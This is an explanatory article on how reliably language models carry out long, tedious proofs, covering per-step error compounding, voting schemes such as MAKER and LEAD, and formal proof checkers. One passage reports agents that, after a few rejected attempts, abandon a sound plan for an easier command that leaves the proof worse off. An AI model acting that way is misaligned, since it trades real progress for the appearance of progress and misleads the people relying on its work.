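# How reliably language models carry out tedious but straightforward proofs

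## What a tedious but straightforward proof is, and what reliability means

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. A proof is tedious but straightforward when anyone trained in the field could name the method in advance, and the remaining work is to carry out many small steps without a mistake. Examples include long case analyses, routine inductions, symbol-by-symbol derivations and traces through a computer program. In some other proofs, the whole difficulty is finding the steps.

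Language models now write both proofs that contain new ideas and proofs that don't, and many mathematicians would like to hand over the tedious part. *Lea* (2026), a paper on software for writing machine-checked proofs, cites a survey in which 66.7% of students and researchers wanted to keep the high-level strategy and delegate the mechanical work. Whether they can do so safely depends on how often the models make mistakes and whether anyone notices.

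### Patience and ideas

A tedious but straightforward proof takes many steps but almost no invention. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses "depth" for the number of steps a solution takes, as distinct from the need to invent something new. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, illustrates the difference. Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental model that had solved five of the six problems. Both models solved Problem 2, a geometry problem described there as a "total grind", and Problem 4, which took a fair amount of case-by-case analysis. Problem 6 required creativity and abstraction, and no model found even the right answer, let alone a proof.

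Whether a proof counts as tedious but straightforward depends on the level of detail. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that an argument a mathematician thinks of as two steps can take hundreds or thousands of steps from first principles, mostly to handle side conditions and corner cases that a person would skip. Conversely, a theorem that people find hard may have a short brute-force proof that a machine finds easily.

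Having a plan doesn't guarantee that a model will finish the proof. *ShannonProver* (2026), a study of proofs in cryptography, describes agents (models that work in a loop and call tools) dropping a plan after a few rejected attempts and switching to a command that was easier to write, even when it left the proof in a worse state. The paper attributes this to "not the absence of a proof idea, but the cost of carrying it out".

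### A simplifier, and the case that fails

A very small programming language might have numbers, variables, addition, multiplication and division, with each program a single expression such as (y × 1) + 0. To run a program, the computer looks up the values of the variables and evaluates the expression from the inside out. Division by zero stops the program without producing an answer.

Now add a simplifier, a routine that tidies an expression before anyone runs it. It too works from the inside out, and it has three rules, in which e stands for any expression:

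- e + 0 becomes e
- e × 1 becomes e
- e × 0 becomes 0

So (y × 1) + 0 shrinks to y + 0 and then to y.

The theorem to prove is that the simplifier preserves meaning. This means that for every expression, and whatever values the variables have, the simplified expression gives the same number as the original, or stops if the original stops. The proof needs no new idea, because the standard method, structural induction, turns it into a list of cases. The prover checks the smallest expressions, then checks, for each way of building a bigger expression out of parts, that simplifying preserves the meaning of the whole if it preserves the meaning of the parts.

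- A number or a variable: the simplifier leaves it alone.
- A division e ÷ f: the simplifier changes only the parts, the parts keep their meaning, and so the quotient does too, including when f comes out as zero.
- A sum or product that fits none of the rules: the same argument.
- e + 0: the value of e plus 0 is the value of e.
- e × 1: the value of e times 1 is the value of e.
- e × 0: the value of e times 0 is 0.

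The e × 0 line is wrong, although it reads just like the two lines above it. If e is 1 ÷ x and x is 0, the original program, (1 ÷ x) × 0, crashes, but the simplified program, 0, runs and returns 0. Saying that "the value of e times 0 is 0" assumes that e has a value. The lines for e + 0 and e × 1 rely on the same assumption, but it does no harm there because e remains after simplification and crashes the program just as before. The e × 0 rule removes e, so the simplified program no longer crashes.

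There are two obvious repairs. One is to weaken the theorem to "whenever the original gives a number, the simplified expression gives the same number", so that every item in the list holds as it stands. The other is to keep the theorem and narrow the rule, so that e × 0 becomes 0 only when e contains no division. Which repair is better depends on whether anyone relies on the program stopping. That is a question about the specification, the formal statement of what a program or theorem is supposed to guarantee, and logic alone does not settle it.

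A careful reader will find the flaw in a list of six lines. But a real compiler, the software that translates programs for a machine, can have hundreds of such rules, and a reader who has just approved two hundred similar lines is more likely to miss a flaw in the next one.

### From a reader's judgement to a program's

The list above is an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language and judged by a reader. It leaves out steps ("the same argument") and relies on the reader to supply them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that no sound and complete algorithm is known for judging an arbitrary proof in natural language. The verdict therefore comes from a person or another model, and it depends on how strict that judge is. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reproduces twelve sets of instructions for a model acting as grader. Under the standard set, the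 grader checks only whether a solution is logically sound and reaches the right final answer. Under a stricter set, the grader must pretend not to know much maths, demand a proper justification for every non-trivial claim and never fill a gap. "The same argument" could easily pass under the standard instructions and fail under the strict ones.

A semi-formal proof leaves less to judgement. It is still written in notation for people to read, but its author numbers the steps and writes beside each one the rule and the earlier steps that justify it. This alone would probably have exposed the problem in the e × 0 case, because the author would have had to write "e has a value" as a step, and no rule or earlier step justifies it.

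A proof is formal when its notation is strict enough for a program to check every step. *A Computational Toolkit for Engagement and Scalable Assessment* (2026) describes a simple example, Logicat, a checker for a large university logic course. The student plans the proof, writes each line and cites a rule for it, and Logicat works out how the general rule matches that line. Logicat checks the lines in order and reports the first one that does not follow.

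A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle does this for mathematics at large. The user first types in the definitions, here the little language, the rules for running it and the simplifier, and then the theorem. The screen shows a goal, meaning what remains to prove, together with the facts available for proving it. The user enters a command, which Lean and Rocq users call a tactic. "Do induction on the expression" replaces the one goal with a separate goal for each way of building an expression. Every further tactic closes a goal, breaks it into smaller ones or fails with an error message. Users may leave a placeholder for a part they have not done yet, but the proof does not count as finished until every placeholder is gone. In the bad case of the simplifier, for a product e × f in which f comes out as 0, the screen would at some point show something like this:

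```
value of e = stop
value of f = 0
⊢ stop = 0
```

The lines above the ⊢ sign are facts the user can use, and the statement after the sign still needs proof. No correct tactic will prove that stopping is the same as returning 0, so the user is rightly stuck here.

Beneath the tactics, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof in a very low-level form. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare that form to compiled machine code, and even experienced users seldom look at it. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes a large formal proof project as a code repository that has to build without errors, which is why agents trained to write code adapt to it so readily. It adds that somebody must also verify the target statements. The kernel checks proofs against the theorem as the user typed it, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls for human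 review wherever that text fails to capture the intended meaning.

### Counting mistakes

Some mistakes matter more than others. A procedural slip is a mistake in notation or in applying a rule that leaves the underlying reasoning intact. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs in a deliberately tiny formal language, in which "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its strategy for one problem correctly but treated the phrase as "(p and q) and r" in the formal version, so the checker rejected the proof at that line. A logical error is a step whose conclusion does not follow from what precedes it. In the simplifier proof, citing the wrong line number would be a slip, whereas "The value of e times 0 is 0" is a logical error.

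The distinction changes the scores a great deal. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a second checker that repairs or overlooks slips and fails a proof only for more serious faults, chiefly gross logical errors. On 400 fairly easy problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% with the strict checker and 94% with the tolerant one. Its reliability on those problems therefore depends on which kind of mistake counts.

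The per-step error rate is the probability that a single step is wrong. The per-proof error rate is the probability that a finished proof contains at least one wrong step, and it rises with length because each added step could be wrong. When proofs are checked, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that fail. The residual error rate is the share of accepted proofs that still contain a logical error after all the checks, which is the rate that matters to someone who wants to rely on the result.

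Suppose a model writes 100 proofs and 20 of them contain a logical error. A checker passes 3 of those 20 and fails 8 of the 80 correct ones. It therefore accepts 75 proofs, 3 of them wrong, so the residual error rate is 4%. If a weaker model gets 50 of 100 proofs wrong and the checker passes and fails proofs at the same rates as before, the residual error rate rises to about 14%. In general, if a share p of the proofs is wrong, and the checker passes a share a of the wrong ones and fails a share b of the correct ones, the residual error rate is pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

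Repeating the check helps less when errors are correlated, meaning they recur across attempts or checkers. A model that tends to write "anything times zero is zero" may well do so on both the first attempt and the tenth, and a second model with the same tendency will accept it.

Mistakes can also be found before anyone accepts the proof. Self-correction means that a model finds and repairs its own mistake without new outside information. External feedback is information about a mistake that comes from a checker, a test, another model or a person. The two are easy to confuse. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), researchers asked an agent to write precise definitions and proofs for an algorithm originally presented without proofs. From the second round on, the agent had to review its own paper, then play the part of outside peer reviewers, then revise. The agent and its simulated reviewers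 fairly quickly judged the paper fit to publish, but the human supervisor disagreed. The simulated reviews count as self-correction because they brought no new information. The researchers also gave the agent the human expert's reviews in each of the three revision rounds. Those reviews were external feedback, and the proofs were correct by the end of the third round.

### The reports of May 2026

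Much of the current interest in tedious proofs goes back to OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, released on 23 April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). The more expensive GPT‑5.5 Pro became available to programmers a day later. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, recounts giving the Pro model open questions about sumsets. For a set A of k whole numbers, hA is the set of all sums of h of them, with repeats allowed, and the question is how large the numbers in A must be for hA to take every possible size. For h = 2, the model improved the known bound from exponential in k to quadratic, the best possible, in 17 minutes and 5 seconds. For larger h, it took about two hours to improve an exponential bound, due to the MIT student Isaac Rajagopal, to a polynomial one. Gowers puts his own mathematical input at zero.

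In comments that Gowers includes, Rajagopal found the construction behind the polynomial bound original and clever. The proof that the construction works is long, but it closely follows his own earlier proof, with new sets in place of the old ones. Most of what the model wrote was therefore a patient application of a known method, though it needed a new idea before it could apply that method. The model wrote that a couple of technical statements still needed checking. Gowers asked it to check them, and it did so in nine minutes.

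Rajagopal, the person best placed to judge the result, called it "almost certainly correct", but that is still one reader's judgement of an informal proof. Gowers suggested that a public archive of such results should admit only those that a human mathematician had certified or, better still, that someone had formalized in a proof assistant.

The post set off a long discussion among programmers on Hacker News. One of them, after briefly using GPT‑5.5 Pro, called it the first model they could steer to correct answers on tedious but straightforward problems. The user said it still made a great many mistakes and needed rigid guidance, meaning detailed outside direction that fixes the statement, the method, the order of work and the rules to follow, but it was better than earlier models at tracing its own reasoning and correcting itself. The user tested whether models could construct a path from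 the start of a program to a suspicious line that looked reachable, and earlier models failed once the path ran through enough function calls. To get accurate results, the user had to wipe the model's working memory before each small part. Another commenter objected that people had said the same of practically every new model for six months. A physics professor wrote that Google's Gemini had found a missing imaginary unit that the professor had missed for days, but had also repeatedly confused two different kinds of object in the same branch of algebra.

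Reports from later in the year were also mixed. By August, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, was confident that if a relatively standard argument solves a problem, a model will very probably find and use it. He was less impressed by the models' sense of which approaches were worth pursuing. That same month, Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, described asking a model to prove a statement by a method he had chosen, a task close to a tedious but straightforward proof. The model returned a four-step proof. One step contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix them, then gave up and found a better argument himself.

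These are impressions from able people, none of whom counted the mistakes. "A great many mistakes" might mean one wrong step in ten or one in a thousand. A proof of several hundred steps would almost certainly fail at the first rate but have a fair chance of success at the second.

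## How errors add up over many simple steps, and what splitting and voting do

Suppose each step of a proof is correct with probability p, independently of the other steps. A proof of s steps is then entirely correct with probability p^s. If each step is 99.9% likely to be correct, a 1,000-step proof is entirely correct about 37% of the time, but at 99% per step it almost never is.

| Chance that one step is right | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | 10,000 steps all right | Length with an even chance of success |
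|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 6,900 steps |

The last column comes from a formula that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives for any target success rate q. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of making no errors drops to q after ln(q) / ln(p) steps. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles that number of steps. An improvement from 98% to 99% would hardly show on a test made of single questions, but it raises the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of no errors from 34 to 69.

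The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. For a proof, the p that matters to a reader is the chance that a step contains no logical error, which is usually higher than the chance that a strict checker would accept it.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models behave this way when the work is trivial and the method is fixed in advance. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each standing for a whole number between −99 and 99. They then named one word at a time, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. This requires no planning or outside knowledge. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the model should report 88 and then 57.

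The first round of tests used Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by the 15th word.

Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running sum, their accuracy slowly declined, though it held up better than in the full task. So the models could do each operation, but they lost accuracy when they had to carry a result forward, and lost more when they also had to look something up. The writer of a long proof also has to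 carry information forward, such as which case is open and what the proof has assumed so far.

The error rate also rose as the task went on, contrary to the formula. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's earlier mistakes were causing later ones. To test this, they replaced the model's past answers in the conversation with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth word. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers grew, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at that point when all the past answers were correct, but they also got worse as the share of wrong answers grew. A likely explanation is that these models learned to continue a text in the most plausible way, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a text full of them.

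Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning never referred back to those answers. Cutting the record down to the last few turns also helped the models that didn't reason, but this works only because continuing the sum requires just the latest total. When asked to recheck their total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of room for text sooner. The reasoning Qwen3 models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

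Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could sum in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than about six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to roughly one mistake per 10,000 steps for GPT-5, 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from 2025, so current ones can probably handle longer sums.

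### The Apple puzzles

A dispute over what such failures mean partly motivated this experiment. In June 2025 a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) recounts that in these tests, models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were perfect on small towers and failed completely beyond about eight disks. Telling the models the winning strategy hardly helped.

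The Apple group's title suggests that the models only appear to reason, but a reply cited in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the same models could write a Python function that produces the complete solution. On that evidence, the models had the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues agree, noting that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before their first mistake.

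A small, constant error rate per move would produce much the same sudden drop in scores at eight disks, without any loss of ability. A player who gets 99% of moves right finishes a five-disk tower (31 moves) without a mistake 73% of the time, an eight-disk tower (255 moves) 8% of the time and a ten-disk tower (1,023 moves) about once in 30,000 attempts.

The reply is also relevant to tedious proofs. A program that works through 200 cases is only a few lines long, and it handles the last case exactly as it handles the first. When a short program can decide every case, having the model write that program is usually better than having it write out the cases. The rest of this section covers work for which no such program is available.

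### MAKER: one step per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that tried to keep errors from compounding without improving the model. The researchers, from the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, ran it on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They chose this puzzle because the right answer at every step is known, which makes errors easy to count, though they concede that a program would solve it at once.

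MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The model returns one move and the resulting arrangement, and the program passes that arrangement to the next call. Each prompt therefore contains no long history, and no earlier mistakes except any already in the arrangement.

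For each move, MAKER collects several answers to the same question and counts identical answers as votes. It keeps collecting answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, then accepts that one.

Before voting, MAKER also discards any reply that does not follow the required format or that runs past 750 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reasoning is that a model that rambles or garbles the format has probably become confused, so repairing the format would only preserve a bad answer. In one long reply from the run, the model treated a disk as free to move even though another disk was on top of it, found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and reasoned in circles until it hit the token limit.

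The voting rule has a neat formula behind it. Take the simplest case, in which the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, however long the two of them are. Those are the odds that the vote ends correctly. Turned into a probability, they give:

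```
chance that a step is right after voting  =  p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)
```

Dividing the top and bottom by p^k and multiplying over s independent steps gives the chance that the whole task is right:

```
chance that all s steps are right  =  [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)
```

If p = 0.99 and s = 1,000,000, a single answer has odds of 99 to 1 of being right. With k = 2 the odds are 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, so a million steps would contain about a hundred mistakes and the task would almost certainly fail. With k = 3 the odds are about 970,000 to 1, so the expected number of mistakes is about one and the chance of none is about 36%. With k = 4 the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the task succeeds about 99% of the time.

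Each extra vote of required lead multiplies the number of steps the system can handle by about 99, so the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the system needs a little over four answers per step on average. Voting is this efficient only when each call is small. If each call covered 1,000 steps, two answers would agree only if all 1,000 steps matched. At this error rate, that would happen so rarely that the computation needed would rise more than ten-thousandfold.

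Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random samples of moves to measure each one's error rate and forecast the cost of a million moves. Small models without extended reasoning were about as accurate on a single move as more advanced ones, and error rates stayed steady as the number of disks grew. Among the company-owned models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini was forecast to be thousands of dollars cheaper than the others. A freely downloadable model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service hosting it was less dependable.

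The run used gpt-4.1-mini and accepted an answer once it led by three votes (k = 3). When the model's replies were short, it got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with a lead of three, but only about 35% with a lead of two. The run needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million in all, and finished without a mistake.

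The results did not quite match the formula, though. If errors were independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire run. When Meyerson and colleagues included the long and badly formatted replies, they found many more such moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and their errors tended to fall on the same moves. Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly by removing some of this overlap.

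Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from the bottom up, and one peg's list was 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The wrong replies mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some wrote 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The vote would have been closer if the wrong replies had all agreed.

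### Hard steps

Everything above requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose instead that on one step the model is right only 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. Voting until one answer leads by 3 votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by 10 gives it less than 2% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes the result worse because voting tends to select the model's most common answer, which here is wrong.

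Pushkin and Abbé, of EPFL and Apple, looked for such steps in another puzzle from the Apple study. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the two groups must swap places. Pieces only move forward, sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one piece of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than MAKER's million. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied a winning strategy.

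On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move, for towers of up to 12 disks, so voting could correct the errors. On Checkers Jumping, most moves had an error rate near zero, but a few had a very high one. On those few moves, the error rate passed 50% for o4-mini once n reached 12, and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, so collecting more votes there makes the wrong move more likely to win.

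The models usually chose the right move but made mistakes in writing out the new position, typically in a long run of identical letters. When a red piece joined a long block of red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add one blue piece too many. Earlier research had found that models of this kind have trouble copying long strings of a repeated symbol. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help, since the disks in the Tower of Hanoi all have different numbers, but leave that for later work. The hard moves also differed a good deal between models, which suggests that a vote among different models might do better than a vote among copies of one.

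Their own remedy, LEAD, lets the model look several moves ahead. For each move, the system first collects n separate one-move answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for runs of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from one move earlier. It discards any run that contradicts a move it has already made. Each remaining run counts as a vote for its answer at the disputed move, and voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

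Starting earlier can make a hard move easy. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its worst move right half the time when it started at that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and reached the same position, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé also tested LEAD without some of its parts. For o4-mini at n = 13, removing the votes from neighbouring positions cut the success rate from 76% to zero, while shortening the runs so that they did not look ahead cut it to 28%.

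The success rates below are shares of complete solutions without a mistake.

| Model | n | One move per call | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
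| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The scores in the voting column do not fall smoothly as the puzzle grows. GPT-5.2 with voting scored 20% at n = 13, 100% at n = 14 and 0% at n = 15. One would expect this if success depends on whether a particular puzzle contains a move that the model reliably gets wrong. LEAD did better on nearly every row, although plain voting beat it for Qwen3-235B at n = 14.

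For o4-mini at n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with about 460,000 for one move per call and about 1.5 million for voting. LEAD also relies on disagreement among its first one-move answers to find the hard moves, so if they are all wrong in the same way, it accepts the mistake without looking ahead. This happened often enough with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen3-235B at n = 16 that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70, which increased the tokens used for a GPT-5.2 solution to more than 43 million.

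### Right once, or right every time

Models from late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on single questions, but their consistency still lags. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models each answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. When success was required on every try and every variant, they averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. The weakest of a dozen representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored only 19% by that measure, but above 98% when any one success was enough.

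Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right about 89% of the time, so most of the drop comes from small error rates compounding. The drop may also overstate the trouble with proofs, because about 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, on questions such as the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

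At this level of accuracy, the tests become a source of error. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), experts audited answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong, and found that mistakes in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the cases. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored above 90% on every set of questions when one correct answer in four tries was enough, and close to 90% per try on all sets but one. If most recorded errors come from the test, a per-step error rate estimated from it can be several times too high, and the compounding formula would then greatly underestimate the model's chance of completing a long proof correctly.

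### From puzzles to proofs

A tedious but straightforward proof looks like a good candidate for splitting. Structural induction, for instance, already divides a proof into cases. These cases are more independent than the moves in a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, where one wrong move spoils every later position. A mistake in one case leaves the others intact, and someone who finds it can repair that case alone. The whole proof still fails if any case fails, so the probability of an error-free result is calculated the same way as for the puzzle.

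Deciding what to put in each call is harder. A player of the Tower of Hanoi needs only the current arrangement of the disks, but a step in a proof may depend on any definition, assumption or earlier result, and someone has to pick out the relevant ones. The faulty case of the simplifier, where e × 0 becomes 0, shows the danger of leaving something out. A call that received only that rule and the usual laws of arithmetic would very likely approve it, because the problem comes from division, which the rule doesn't mention. But if the prompt includes everything, the model again has to work with a long text. A proof assistant's screen is a reasonable compromise, though the user may still need to find an earlier lemma that is not on it.

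Meyerson and colleagues ran a small experiment on long multiplication in which the model had to work out how to split up each problem. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to break a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit pairs with 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but multiplication splits into very regular pieces. Meyerson and colleagues describe finding tasks that are hard to split this way as an open problem.

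Proof steps also vary much more in difficulty than moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so average error rates can be misleading. For example, a model might get 199 of the 200 cases in a compiler proof right with probability 99.9% each, but get the remaining case right only 30% of the time, always making the same mistake otherwise. Its average error rate is under half a percent. If every case had that error rate, voting with a lead of 3 would almost guarantee a perfect proof. But with one attempt per case, the whole proof is correct about 25% of the time, and voting lowers that to about 7%. Voting makes the 199 easy cases, which were already reliable, almost certain to be right, but it makes the hard case less likely to be right because the repeated mistake usually wins the vote. Anyone estimating reliability from a random sample of 20 cases would miss the hard one 90% of the time.

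Voting on proofs requires deciding which answers count as the same. MAKER can compare two moves symbol by symbol, but two correct proofs of the same case may use different words, a different order or a different lemma. Exact comparison would scatter the correct proofs over many candidates and might leave a popular mistake in the lead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can make the same mistake as the voters. Another option is to ask only whether the case holds, yes or no. Those answers are easy to compare, but the wrong votes can no longer split. They did split at move 10,241 of the Tower of Hanoi, whereas in a yes-or-no vote a plausible falsehood such as "the value of e times 0 is 0" collects them all.

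A formal proof needs no vote, because a checker can accept or reject each attempt on its own. If a model proves a true case only 30% of the time, a vote among its attempts will probably go wrong, but with a checker, one correct proof is enough. Ten independent attempts include at least one correct proof about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.7^10 is about 0.97, though correlated errors would lower that figure. If all ten attempts fail, the user has an unfinished case and ten error messages, whereas a vote would have produced a finished proof with a mistake in it.

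## Which errors remain when every step of a formal proof is checked

When a checker rejects a proof, it reports the line where it stopped and the reason. Thousands of such reports show which mistakes models make and how often. Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected them with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks. They gave most of the tasks to 24 models between April 2025 and March 2026. The results cover only first attempts, each made in a single call without tools or feedback from the checker.

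### A logic that fits in a prompt

A model's score on a test in Lean depends on both how well it reasons and how well it knows Lean, with its thousands of tactics and lemmas. ProofGrid mostly avoids the second factor by using NDL, a tiny language for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The prompt describes the whole language and gives examples. The problems use bare letters for statements, so knowing a lot of mathematics doesn't help.

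Each line of an NDL proof has a set of formulas that hold there. The set starts with only the premises. A line can add a formula by applying one of 24 rules to formulas already in the set. A line can also open a block, which adds an assumption to the set until the block closes.

Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if not A then C" and "if C then D", and the goal is "B or D". The proof first states that A either holds or doesn't. One block assumes A, derives B from the first premise and weakens it to "B or D". Another block assumes "not A" and derives C, then D, then "B or D". The last line cites both blocks to conclude "B or D". If a line used A after its block had closed, the checker would stop at that line.

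The basic writing task has 400 problems built from random formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used a solver to ensure that every conclusion follows from its premises and that every premise is needed. The median problem has three true-or-false variables, so it can be settled by checking at most eight cases. The shortest correct proof that any model wrote for a problem had a median length of 19 lines and a maximum of 61.

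### A sound plan with the wrong grouping

Gemini 2.5 Pro's misreading of a chain of "and"s, mentioned earlier, came in one of the larger problems. The proof may assume four things:

1. either "if A then not (E or not C)", or "not B, and (C or E)"
2. either "E and not E", or "if B then F"
3. E
4. B

It must show "B or C", and also that if B holds, then F holds and A does not.

Gemini's plan was correct in every detail. "B or C" follows directly from B. To prove F, Gemini split the second assumption into two cases. The first, "E and not E", is impossible, and the second, "if B then F", gives F because B holds. To show that A is false, it split the first assumption. In one case, A would rule out E, but E holds. The other case includes "not B", which is false because B holds.

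Gemini then had to write this in NDL, where the four assumptions are joined in one long chain of "and"s. The rule that extracts the left side of an "and" returns only the opening part of the chain, but Gemini wrote down a longer piece that included E, so its proof failed near the top.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou built their second, tolerant checker for cases like this. It first repairs the text, for example by adding a missing brace or changing square brackets to round ones. It then checks the proof step by step, accepting sound inferences despite mistakes in how the model wrote them. It treats "not not A" as A and "B and A" as "A and B", and it accepts a step that cites the rule for the left side of a formula instead of the one for the right. It stops when a conclusion doesn't follow or when a rule is applied to the wrong kind of formula, such as the "and" rule to an "or".

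The tolerant checker still rejects some proofs whose reasoning is valid. In one, DeepSeek's reasoning model showed that one case gives the goal and the other is impossible, but the rule for case analysis requires both cases to end in the same formula.

### How quickly the slips declined

The table shows results for nine of the 24 models on the 400 basic problems. Repairs are the procedural slips that the tolerant checker fixed or ignored.

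| Model | Syntax repairs | Other repairs | Repairs per proof | Strict score | Tolerant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,027 | 171 | 3.0 | 10% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 649 | 363 | 2.5 | 30% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1,971 | 313 | 5.7 | 21% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 176 | 291 | 1.2 | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 274 | 0.9 | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 131 | 156 | 0.7 | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 29 | 0.1 | 93% | 99% |
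| GPT-5.2 | 71 | 8 | 0.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 12 | 0.2 | 92% | 99% |

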